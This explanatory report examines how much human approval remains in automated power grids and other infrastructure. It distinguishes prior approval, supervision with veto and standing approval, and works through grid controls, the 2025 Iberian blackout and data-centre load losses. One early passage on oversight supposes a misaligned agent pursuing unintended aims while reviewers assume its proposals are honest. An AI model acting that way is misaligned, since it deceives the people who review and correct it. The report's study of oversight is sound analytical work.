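# How much human approval remains in automated critical infrastructure

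## What counts as human approval, and how can it be measured?

Human approval of an automated system is a person's consent for a machine to act on equipment, money or traffic. A person can give that consent for a single act, such as opening one circuit breaker, or in advance for a whole class of acts, such as every change in a generator's output within a certain range. Power grids, factories, payment systems, financial markets and transport networks depend on both. A household thermostat is a simple example of consent in advance. Someone sets it to 20 degrees in October, and the boiler then fires thousands of times over the winter without further approval. That person has approved only the setpoint of 20 degrees, which is the target value the automatic controller is designed to hold.

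Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm a whole society. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union usage and defines it as physical or virtual assets essential to functions such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. The EU's 2022 directive on critical entities names eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Most factories fall outside that list, but they belong in the comparison because they run on the same kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risks to infrastructure, adds that these systems use old equipment, operate under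 tight constraints, depend on one another and have little tolerance for failure. These conditions affect approval because operators cannot pause a power grid while an official reads a request.

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or placing an order, as well as give answers. Definitions vary, which affects what can be counted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define agents as pursuing goals with little or no human oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent by its tools alone. An agent that must wait for a person's consent at every step fits Anthropic's definition but does not fit the Safety Report's well, so a count based on the Safety Report's would leave out the agents that people supervise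 most closely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing criteria, most agents are not fully autonomous, which is another reason to define them by tools.

Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned agent pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This differs from malfunction, in which the system fails at its task, and from misuse, in which a person directs it towards harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, but not agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as engineered. The distinction matters for human approval because a reviewer looking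 for mistakes normally assumes that the proposal is an honest attempt at the job.

### Three kinds of approval

Discussions of automation often focus on whether there is a "human in the loop". The International AI Safety Report's glossary defines the phrase strictly, as people reviewing and approving actions before execution. Ordinary usage is looser, and the phrase can mean that someone consents to every action, that someone is watching a screen, or that someone wrote the rules last year. One control-room operator may approve some actions, monitor others, and set rules for the rest in a single shift. The operator then counts as "in the loop" by any standard, even though no human approved most of the decisions made during the shift before they were carried out.

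This report distinguishes three arrangements. Under prior approval, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. Under supervision with veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Under standing approval, people approve rules and limits in advance, and the machine acts within them without further approval. A simple way to tell which one applies is to consider what would happen if the operator left the room. Under prior approval, the work would stop and a queue would build up. Under supervision with veto, the actions would go ahead without anyone having looked at them. Under standing approval, the operator's absence would make no difference until something reached a limit.

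Sharma and Pursiainen use four categories for infrastructure. Their "human-in-the-loop" mode is prior approval, and their "human-on-the-loop" mode is supervision with veto. They regard this as the crucial distinction because a supervisor may or may not use a veto, whereas consent is part of the decision itself. They also separate "human-in-command", where people set goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, from full automation with the human "out of the loop". This second distinction is hard to maintain, because their fully automated systems still work within safety constraints that somebody defined in advance. People are "in command" when they decide what such a machine can do and "out of the loop" when it later acts, so standing approval covers both categories.

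Some arrangements combine standing and prior approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI models, describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run alone under normal conditions but make it halt for a person when it meets a specific risk signal, such as an irreversible operation. The agent has standing approval within those limits and needs prior approval to go beyond them. The review also lists inspection after the event as a form of oversight. This may be useful, but it is not approval, because the action has already happened and the inspector can only try to reverse it or tighten the rules for next time.

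These terms describe formal authority. When a person approves actions without reviewing them, their prior approval is only formal, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates the system as more autonomous than its written policy suggests.

### The older scales of automation

For almost fifty years, engineers have tried to grade how work is divided between people and machines. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators. At the lower levels the person decides, and the computer at most offers options or recommends one. At level 5 (prior approval), the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 (supervision with veto), it chooses an action, informs the person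 and goes ahead unless stopped. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

This scale has no level for standing approval, because it grades a single decision at the moment a person or machine makes it and leaves out the earlier decision about what the machine may do. A machine at level 7 or above gets the same rating whether it works within narrow limits that a committee reviewed for months or with almost no limits.

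Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system might collect and interpret every reading automatically and still leave the final act to a person. This improves the study of approval because it shows that a person can consent at the last stage even when almost everything they know about the case has been produced automatically. The paper also changed level 6 from the 1978 wording, in which the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop it, to one that gave the person a restricted time to veto. Level 6 now covers both a veto period of an hour and one of two seconds.

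Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, call the predictive value of the model underlying these scales questionable and doubt that such frameworks help people design or run highly automated systems. Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously others had taken the published levels. The objection is stronger against using a level to predict how well operators will perform than against using levels 5 and 6 to describe who must consent, which is all that a study of approval needs from them.

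Researchers still grade automation despite the criticism. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) uses levels and stages, though it makes the right choice depend on the situation and requires a return to lower levels of automation when the system develops a fault. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role. The fourth is the "approver" and the fifth is the "observer", who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. A machine that needs approval ranks higher here than on the 1978 scale, where it sits in the middle, because the agent asks for consent only when it gets stuck or when an action is risky or consequential, and the user may set these conditions beforehand. A level number therefore means little without the name of the scale, and two systems that both "require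 approval" may leave very different amounts of work to people.

### Six questions to ask of an automated decision

A more useful description of an automated decision answers six questions.

1. Who starts it? The trigger may be a person, a timetable, a sensor reading or the output of another machine. A person who starts a process usually knows why it is running. A person who receives a machine's proposal has to find out.

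2. Which kind of approval applies? The answer may change with size or circumstances, as it does under an escalation trigger, and in that case the description needs the threshold as well.

3. How long is the intervention window? This is the time between a decision and its effect in which a person could still stop it. If the window is shorter than the time a competent person needs to understand the case, supervision with veto has become standing approval in practice, whatever the manual says. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for AI systems that write, defend and attack software, counts a window too short for competent review among the grounds for letting the machine act alone.

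4. What are the operating limits? These are the bounds within which the system may act, such as a range of output, a price band or a credit limit. Under standing approval they are the substance of what people agreed to.

5. Who may change the limits? It may be the operator on shift, an engineer, a manager, a supplier with remote access or a regulator. The machine itself is the candidate to rule out. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the EU's AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override.

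6. Can anyone undo the action? *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as separate from the question of approval. Whether a person must consent depends on how the designers set up the system; whether the effect is reversible depends on the action and on the practical cost of rolling it back. A signature does nothing to make an irreversible act reversible.

The answers interact. A short window matters little if the next instruction can cancel the last one, but a great deal if the action breaks equipment or sends money that can't be recovered. Wide limits are easier to defend when few people can widen them further. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for AI that operators deliberately restrict in authority, connectivity and possible damage, through measures such as narrow permissions, rollback paths and points where a person must approve. Their definition covers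 approval, limits and reversal but not who may change the limits, which is a common omission.

### How approval moves from acts to settings

As the number of decisions grows, people stop approving them one at a time and start approving the settings that govern them. Anthropic's study shows this change among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Experienced users had replaced prior approval with standing approval and the option to interrupt. Software is a forgiving field in which to do this, so the percentages do not carry over to a substation or a chemical plant. But infrastructure operators had the same problem of more actions than anyone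 can read long before AI agents existed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and recommends the exchange. It argues that an organisation should gain scale by widening the limits, never by giving each request less attention, and that it should record every widening as a decision, with the name of the person who made it. This seems right, and it implies that the right to change a limit is in effect a right to approve in bulk. Suppose a company's software pays invoices of up to £1,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a clerk. A clerk who approves an invoice for £9,000 has consented to one payment, while a manager who raises the automatic limit to £10,000 has consented to every invoice between the old limit and the new one, including those from suppliers the company has not yet heard of. The manager's change takes a few seconds and may not appear in any record of payments. A list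 of who may approve individual payments would not show who can make such a change.

Writing a good limit in advance is also harder than judging a case. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people set rules for an AI agent before it worked through a simulated day. For each category of action they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". Three categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so "allow" could let through unwanted actions, "never" could block useful ones, and no rule could separate the two. Private data was an easier case, because every action in that category went too far and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the request arrived. People who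 set limits for a power plant have far more expertise and time than these participants had, but they also have to write one rule for cases that nobody has seen yet.

### A worked count

Suppose, with invented figures, that a grid control area sends generators an automatic signal every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day, to adjust their output slightly and keep supply and demand in balance. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, software also sends out a new dispatch, which sets output levels for the larger plants. Operators watch the dispatches and can block any of them. A person approves each of the day's 40 switching orders, which connect or disconnect lines and other equipment. Assume that each signal moves 2 megawatts (MW), each dispatch 100 MW and each switching order 500 MW.

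| Action | Kind of approval | Number in the day | Share of actions | Megawatts moved | Share of megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output signals | Standing approval | 21,600 | 98.5% | 43,200 | 47% |
| Five-minute dispatches | Supervision with veto | 288 | 1.3% | 28,800 | 31% |
| Switching orders | Prior approval | 40 | 0.2% | 20,000 | 22% |

In one day, staff approved 40 of 21,928 actions beforehand, or about 0.2%. The same staff approved 20,000 of the 92,000 megawatts moved that day, or about 22%.

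The 0.2% figure gives a 2 MW adjustment the same weight as the disconnection of a major line. It also depends on how often signals are sent. If they went out every two seconds, the share would fall to 0.09% although no one's authority had changed. The figure is also easy to misread as an approval rate, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as approved proposals divided by reviewed proposals, where both numbers must refer to the same class of action. If operators had reviewed 50 proposed switching orders and refused 10, their approval rate would be 80%. A record of executed actions would omit the 10 refusals, which are the best available evidence that requiring approval affected what was done.

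Weighting by megawatts corrects for size but introduces other distortions. Half the output signals may push upwards and half downwards, in which case 43,200 MW of movement produces no net change. A switching order mostly changes the path that power takes, so adding its megawatts to those of a generator mixes unlike things. Megawatts also leave out duration. If each signal holds for four seconds, each dispatch for five minutes and each switching order for six hours, the totals in megawatt-hours are 48, 2,400 and 120,000, respectively. By that measure, people approved 98% of the day's activity. None of these weights measures harm, since a 500 MW order for planned maintenance may affect no customer.

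None of the versions counts changes to settings. If an engineer doubled the size of each output signal from 2 MW to 4 MW, the signals would move 86,400 MW in a day, and the share under prior approval would drop from 22% to about 15%. That one change would affect the result more than any of the 40 switching orders. A fair measure would have to report each kind of approval separately for each class of action, and list changes to limits alongside them.

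### Published counts

No one appears to have published a count of approvals across infrastructure sectors. The closest data come from Anthropic's analysis of AI agents in general, which sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions by agents) made through its public programming interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

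The 73% is a broad category that may include all three kinds of approval, and Claude, not a human, classified the calls from whatever context it could see. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls. Because the data count each action separately, work done in many small steps has more weight than work done in a few, much as the four-second signals far outnumber everything else in the grid example. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that a customer may review an agent's work after the period the data cover.

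*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of "loops", specifications that let a coding agent work repeatedly without step-by-step prompting. It finds human approval in 36% of them, mostly where actions are destructive, financial, external or affect live systems. Because this figure is a share of designs, a loop that asks for approval once a year counts as much as one that asks every minute. The 36% therefore neither contradicts nor supports Anthropic's 73%.

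Industry surveys cover infrastructure more directly but measure human approval less directly. Schneider Electric, a supplier of industrial automation, surveyed 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries for its *Global Autonomous Maturity Report* (2026), and 31.5% called greater autonomy a critical priority for the next five years. These answers record what executives want and how they rate their own companies. A plant's rating could rise without any change in which actions need human approval.

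Counting human approvals across sectors would require an agreed unit, which is hard to find when one industry acts in four-second signals, another in payments and another in train movements. Authority can be compared instead, through the rules, contracts and operating procedures that state who must consent to an action, who may stop it and who sets the limits.

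## Which decisions does a power grid carry out without a person?

Engineers approve the fastest actions on a power grid in advance. They choose the settings months or years ahead, and equipment then acts on them within milliseconds or seconds. People begin to approve individual actions on timescales of about five minutes, and they still approve most slower ones, such as taking a line out of service or starting a power plant.

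A power grid carries out some decisions without a person because its frequency or voltage can leave its safe range in less time than an operator needs to read an alarm. Wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe or 60 Hz in North America. When generation exceeds consumption, the frequency rises. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, so a shortage in one region lowers the frequency everywhere. Voltage is more local and can be too high in one province while normal in the next.

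| Decision | Typical time scale | Kind of approval | Main operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay disconnects equipment | Tens of milliseconds, unless set to wait | Standing approval | Thresholds of current, voltage or frequency, and time delays |
| Pre-programmed emergency scheme | Under a second to several seconds | Standing approval | A list of triggering events and a fixed response to each |
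| Automatic load shedding at low frequency | Under a second once the frequency crosses a threshold | Standing approval | Frequency steps and the share of customers in each |
| Governor adjusts a generator | Seconds | Standing approval | Strength of response, minimum and maximum output |
| Automatic generation control | A signal every few seconds, with effects over minutes | Standing approval | Range and speed of change that each plant has offered |
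| Economic dispatch | Every five minutes | Prior approval or supervision with veto, depending on the control room | Plants' offers and the capacity of lines |
| Switching of lines and other equipment | Minutes in an emergency, days for planned work | Prior approval | Equipment ratings, voltage range, safety rules |
| Ordered load shedding | Minutes | Prior approval | Megawatts ordered, customers exempted |
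| Commitment of power plants | Hours to days ahead | Prior approval of a largely computed schedule | Start-up times and required reserves |
| Restoration after a blackout | Minutes for a step, hours for the whole | Prior approval | The restoration plan and the balance of each restored area |

### Decisions that take seconds or less

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a limit. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, describes a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States that suffered six faults in quick succession in July 2024. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds before protection cleared it. A person takes roughly 250 milliseconds to react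 to a light, so people can approve only the relay's settings, which are the threshold and the delay before the breaker opens. If the threshold is too low or the delay too short, the breaker disconnects healthy equipment. If the threshold is too high or the delay too long, equipment burns before the breaker opens.

A relay that monitors one line cannot respond to a danger involving several, so engineers design emergency schemes in advance, which North American operators call remedial action schemes. One might specify that if both lines out of a valley fail while its hydroelectric plant is producing more than 800 megawatts (MW), two of the turbines disconnect immediately. Operators often choose when to arm such a scheme, and the equipment then triggers it automatically if the specified conditions occur.

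Automatic load shedding is the last defence against a shortage of generation. In continental Europe, the first stage disconnects customers when the frequency falls to 49 Hz, and later stages disconnect more as it falls to 48 Hz. Relays in substations open local lines that planners selected long in advance, so nobody in the control room chooses which streets lose power.

A generator's governor handles smaller disturbances by changing the flow of steam, water or fuel into the turbine. Its main setting, the droop, fixes how strongly it reacts:

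change in output = rated output × (frequency deviation ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop

If the frequency of a 60 Hz grid falls by 0.06 Hz, the governor on a 500 MW generator with a 5% droop adds 10 MW. The fall is 0.1% of normal frequency, 0.1% divided by 5% is 2%, and 2% of 500 MW is 10 MW. In practice, governors ignore very small deviations. Governors halt a fall in frequency but do not reverse it, because the extra output lasts only as long as the frequency stays low. Returning the frequency to 60 Hz requires a central correction.

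### Area control error

Automatic generation control (AGC) makes that correction. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, describe it as the program that dispatches plants to maintain both system frequency and scheduled interchange, which is the power that an operator's area has agreed to exchange with its neighbours. AGC combines the two aims in one number, the area control error (ACE). In simplified form:

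ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is positive when the area exports. The frequency bias, B, estimates how much the area's generators and loads respond by themselves when the frequency changes. It is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. Suppose B is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, interchange is on schedule and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. The error is 0 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02), or −20 MW, so generation in the area must rise by 20 MW.

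The interchange term identifies which area caused the imbalance. Suppose a 500 MW plant fails in a neighbouring area with the same B, and the frequency settles 0.02 Hz low across the whole grid. Automatic responses in the first area add 20 MW, which flows to the neighbour as unscheduled export. The first area's error is 20 − 20 = 0, so AGC does not change its plants' output and the export continues. The neighbour replaces 20 MW of its loss itself and receives the other 480 MW as unscheduled imports. Its error is −480 − 20 = −500 MW, which matches the output of the plant it lost. Each area's software can therefore calculate its own share of the correction without operators phoning each other to find the fault.

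AGC repeats this calculation every few seconds and divides the correction among plants that have agreed to follow its signals. Each plant's offer limits how far and how fast the signals can change its output. The operator on shift can suspend the program or remove a single plant from it, but does not see or approve the individual signals. B also limits the program, though less obviously. Engineers usually review it about once a year, and a poor estimate would distort every correction until the next review.

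### Decisions that people still approve

Every five minutes, economic dispatch software looks for the cheapest set of output levels that will meet expected demand without overloading a line. In some control rooms, a dispatcher must approve each solution before it takes effect. In others, the dispatcher supervises and can veto it. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a solution may cover hundreds of plants and the dispatcher has a few minutes at most, so nobody recalculates it. An experienced dispatcher can notice an absurd-looking number or an outdated demand forecast, and can keep the previous solution while someone investigates.

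Switching is the clearest case of prior approval on the grid. For planned work, engineers write the sequence of steps, a colleague checks it, and the operator gives the instructions one at a time to a crew that repeats them back, because the crew's lives may depend on a line staying dead. The main exception is automatic reclosing. After a relay has disconnected a line, a timer commonly reconnects it, because many faults, such as a lightning strike or a branch brushing the wire, last only a moment.

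Ordered load shedding affects customers in the same way as automatic shedding but is approved differently. When the grid operator sees a shortage coming, it orders distribution companies to disconnect a stated number of megawatts. Those companies choose which districts lose power, usually rotating among them and sparing hospitals where they can. Whether shedding is ordered or automatic depends largely on whether there are minutes of warning or seconds.

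Commitment is the decision about which plants will run. A large thermal plant may need many hours to start, so a choice made on Sunday evening limits what an operator can do at noon on Monday. An auction sets much of the schedule. In Spain, plants submit offers to the market, and the system operator, Red Eléctrica, then checks that the result is compatible with secure supply (Red Eléctrica, 2025). People mostly approve exceptions, such as a plant that the grid needs but the auction left out.

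Operators who have the authority to decide can still decide badly. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, and that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in an entire career. (In the 2003 North American blackout, operators in one control room didn't notice that their alarms had failed.) They see many opportunities for further automation, including AI tools, provided staff can take manual control when a tool fails. That condition is reasonable for dispatch and switching, where staff have time to take control, but it offers no protection when an event is over in ten seconds.

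### What people had decided before the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and calls it the first of its kind. Excessive voltage caused power plants to disconnect from the grid, whereas earlier large blackouts in Europe had other mechanisms.

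The sequence depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power. When voltage is high, operators connect a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power.

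Some of the relevant decisions had been made years earlier. Spanish rules allowed voltage on the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report. The grid could therefore lawfully run at a voltage at which some generators were allowed to disconnect. Other rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Spain's shunt reactors had no automatic switching, so an operator had to decide when to connect each one.

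On the evening of 27 April 2025, a generating unit in Andalusia that was scheduled to run all the next day became unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator ran security assessments in the morning and concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. The operator approved this arrangement in advance, based on calculations and with time to think. The regional coordination centre, which checks operators' plans across borders, had also judged the grid secure.

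Shortly after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded with measures from a jointly agreed procedure, which the two companies continually update, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). They connected more lines, including 11 in Spain (*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, 2026), reduced exports from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry constant power. The swings died down, but each line now carried less power. The lines therefore produced more reactive power than they absorbed, and voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors to support voltage when it dipped during the swings. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's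 *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

### What equipment did in the final seconds

From 12:32 onwards no human decision had any measurable effect on the outcome. The sequence below combines ENTSO-E's figures with Power Magazine's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power as a result; voltage climbs |
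| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage protection, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |
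| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose own relays then disconnected them. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), drawing on the final report, states that the plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power just before the trip. The voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below even the stricter 420 kV limit. Relays at power plants often measure voltage inside the plant's own network, where it can be higher and where control rooms generally do not monitor it. An operator who checked the transmission voltage near Granada one second before the trip would have seen a reading within limits.

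The operators had unused shunt reactors available, but less time to switch them on than they needed to make the decision. Albustami and Taha, citing the panel's analysis, report that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only equipment that adjusts itself could have limited the voltage rise. The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically, which would replace prior approval with standing approval.

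Automatic load shedding worked as designed during the Iberian blackout but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, which shows up as low frequency. In this case the frequency fell late, as a consequence of the overvoltage, and disconnecting customers can raise voltage further because it lightens the load on the lines. How well standing approval works depends on whether the people who gave it anticipated the emergency. It worked well on the border with France, where the links separated automatically, which spared the rest of Europe, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes.

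The panel found that many protective settings at power plants did not match the rules or the needs of the system, so the blackout is not a simple case for more automation. Some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass, because somebody had chosen their limits badly or left them at the manufacturer's default. Several conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected, and Spanish rules set no financial penalty for the shortfall.

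Blame for the blackout is disputed. Red Eléctrica says it "did not fail" and that the report shows no breach on its part that could have caused the outage, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel had no mandate to assign liability. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with Europe. These reserves depend on rules, investment and which generators are scheduled the day before, so the most important approvals were made well before noon on the day of the blackout.

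Better information might have improved the decisions made during the swings. Albustami and Taha propose software that tests how each candidate action, such as connecting a line, would affect the relays at nearby plants. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection before controls could respond. To use the software, a real control room would need reliable relay settings from a very large number of plants, and the panel's findings about those settings suggest that this is a long way off. The software would, however, help at 12:20, when a person could still choose which action to take.

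### Restoring supply

After a blackout, people approve each step of restoring power. Most power plants need outside electricity to start. Operators can bring it from a neighbouring grid that still has power or use a black start, in which a specially equipped plant starts without outside electricity and supplies a small island of nearby customers. They then enlarge the islands and join them, matching frequency and voltage before each connection.

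Spain used both methods. The 400 kV substation at Hernani, near the French border, had power again at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Eight black-start islands were running by 15:30. Black-start attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from adjoining zones. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and connected to Spain at 18:36 Spanish time. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00. By 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

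Two of the obstacles Power Magazine lists bear directly on approval. Voice communications failed at distribution companies and power plants, and an operator who cannot reach a plant cannot give it instructions or hear that it is ready. Renewable generation that operators could not control also disturbed the balance of the small islands. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of blackout-proof voice communication, realistic black-start tests every three years, and clear rules for reconnecting small solar installations. Much of the 15-hour restoration was spent starting machines and finding out what still worked, so it would be unfair to blame human approval for how much longer it took than the 90-second collapse.

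### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Customers' equipment carries out some of the automatic decisions on a grid, as does equipment at utilities and power plants. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a line in Virginia. Reclosing equipment at both ends reconnected the line several times while the fault was still there, causing six faults and six brief voltage dips in the area within 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. NERC's review found that all of it came from data centres and that utility equipment had disconnected none of it.

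Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to batteries the instant the grid voltage dips. Many switch back moments later. Some sites in Virginia also counted the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, a site moved to backup power and stayed there until somebody reconnected it by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above nominal, so operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that produces reactive power.

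The data centres left the grid under standing approval and returned under prior approval, and they gave both approvals themselves. The grid operators had not anticipated the loss. Shalin Savalia, a data-centre engineer, argues in the Power Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, because moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing and losing its computers costs a great deal. The fault, in Savalia's account, was that nobody had coordinated the counting scheme with the reclosing sequence. This is persuasive, and it exposes a gap in any company-by-company inventory of approvals, since each owner had approved its own limits but nobody had approved the simultaneous loss of 1,500 MW.

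A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service and data centres withdrew 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the voltage, and in response a second group withdrew another 1,099 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, put the total loss of demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. Generation now exceeded demand, so the area control error was positive and generation had to fall. PJM brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, against a standard of 30 minutes, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

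People therefore took part in the recovery but not in the event itself. How long that will be enough is uncertain. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these reductions happen in seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response. NERC had already issued an alert in May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which calls on grid planners to collect data centres' protective settings and to treat a change in those settings as grounds for a new study. It also asks operators to set up direct communication with the sites. Companies had to report their progress, but the alert carries no penalty for inaction.

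On 1 August 2026, Texas introduced requirements for large loads to stay connected through brief disturbances. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December 2026, though PJM expects the requirements on staying connected only in 2027. These requirements would turn a private setting into an operating limit that the grid operator helps to choose.

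### Fleets of batteries, inverters and flexible demand

A home battery or a rooftop solar panel is too small to matter to the grid on its own. Companies called aggregators combine thousands of them with car chargers, water heaters and industrial equipment that can shift its consumption, and sell the total to the grid as though it were one power plant. The household approves this once, usually in a contract that may reserve part of the battery for its own use, limit how far the room temperature can vary or cap the number of interventions in a year. Within those limits, a single platform sends the commands to all the devices and charges and discharges the battery without further approval.

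A customer approves the contract, the aggregator's staff approve a bidding strategy, and a market or grid operator accepts an offer for a certain number of megawatts. Software then divides that number among the devices. Nobody in this chain approves what a particular battery does at a given moment. Some customers can override a command, which gives them supervision with veto over one device, but they aren't supervising it when they are out or asleep.

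Home batteries controlled together can shift as much power as a power station supplies. A battery that goes from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts changes the balance of the grid by 10 kilowatts. If 35,500 of them did so together, the change would be 355 MW, as much as the generation lost near Granada. This makes a well-run fleet valuable, since it can respond within seconds to a shortage that would otherwise need a large plant on standby. The people who set limits for such a platform have to consider the whole fleet's output and how fast it can change, because a limit on each battery protects the household but does little to protect the grid.

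Devices can also act together without any platform, because they share a setting. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, which was harmless while there were few of them. By 2012 there were so many that the government ordered owners to change the setting, to prevent a sudden loss of generation on a sunny day. In Spain on 28 April 2025, many rooftop inverters (the devices that convert a solar panel's output to alternating current) disconnected as voltage rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these installations, and the panel had to rely on manufacturers for data about their behaviour. Whoever writes the factory settings for such equipment, or the rule behind them, in effect approves the grid's response.

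Large customers are beginning to make similar agreements about their demand. Federal regulators have told six American grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, and the options under discussion include service for customers that agree to use less power on request. A data centre with such a contract would still switch to its batteries and generators, but the grid operator would decide when, within limits the data centre had accepted in advance.

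## Which industrial processes run without an operator's consent?

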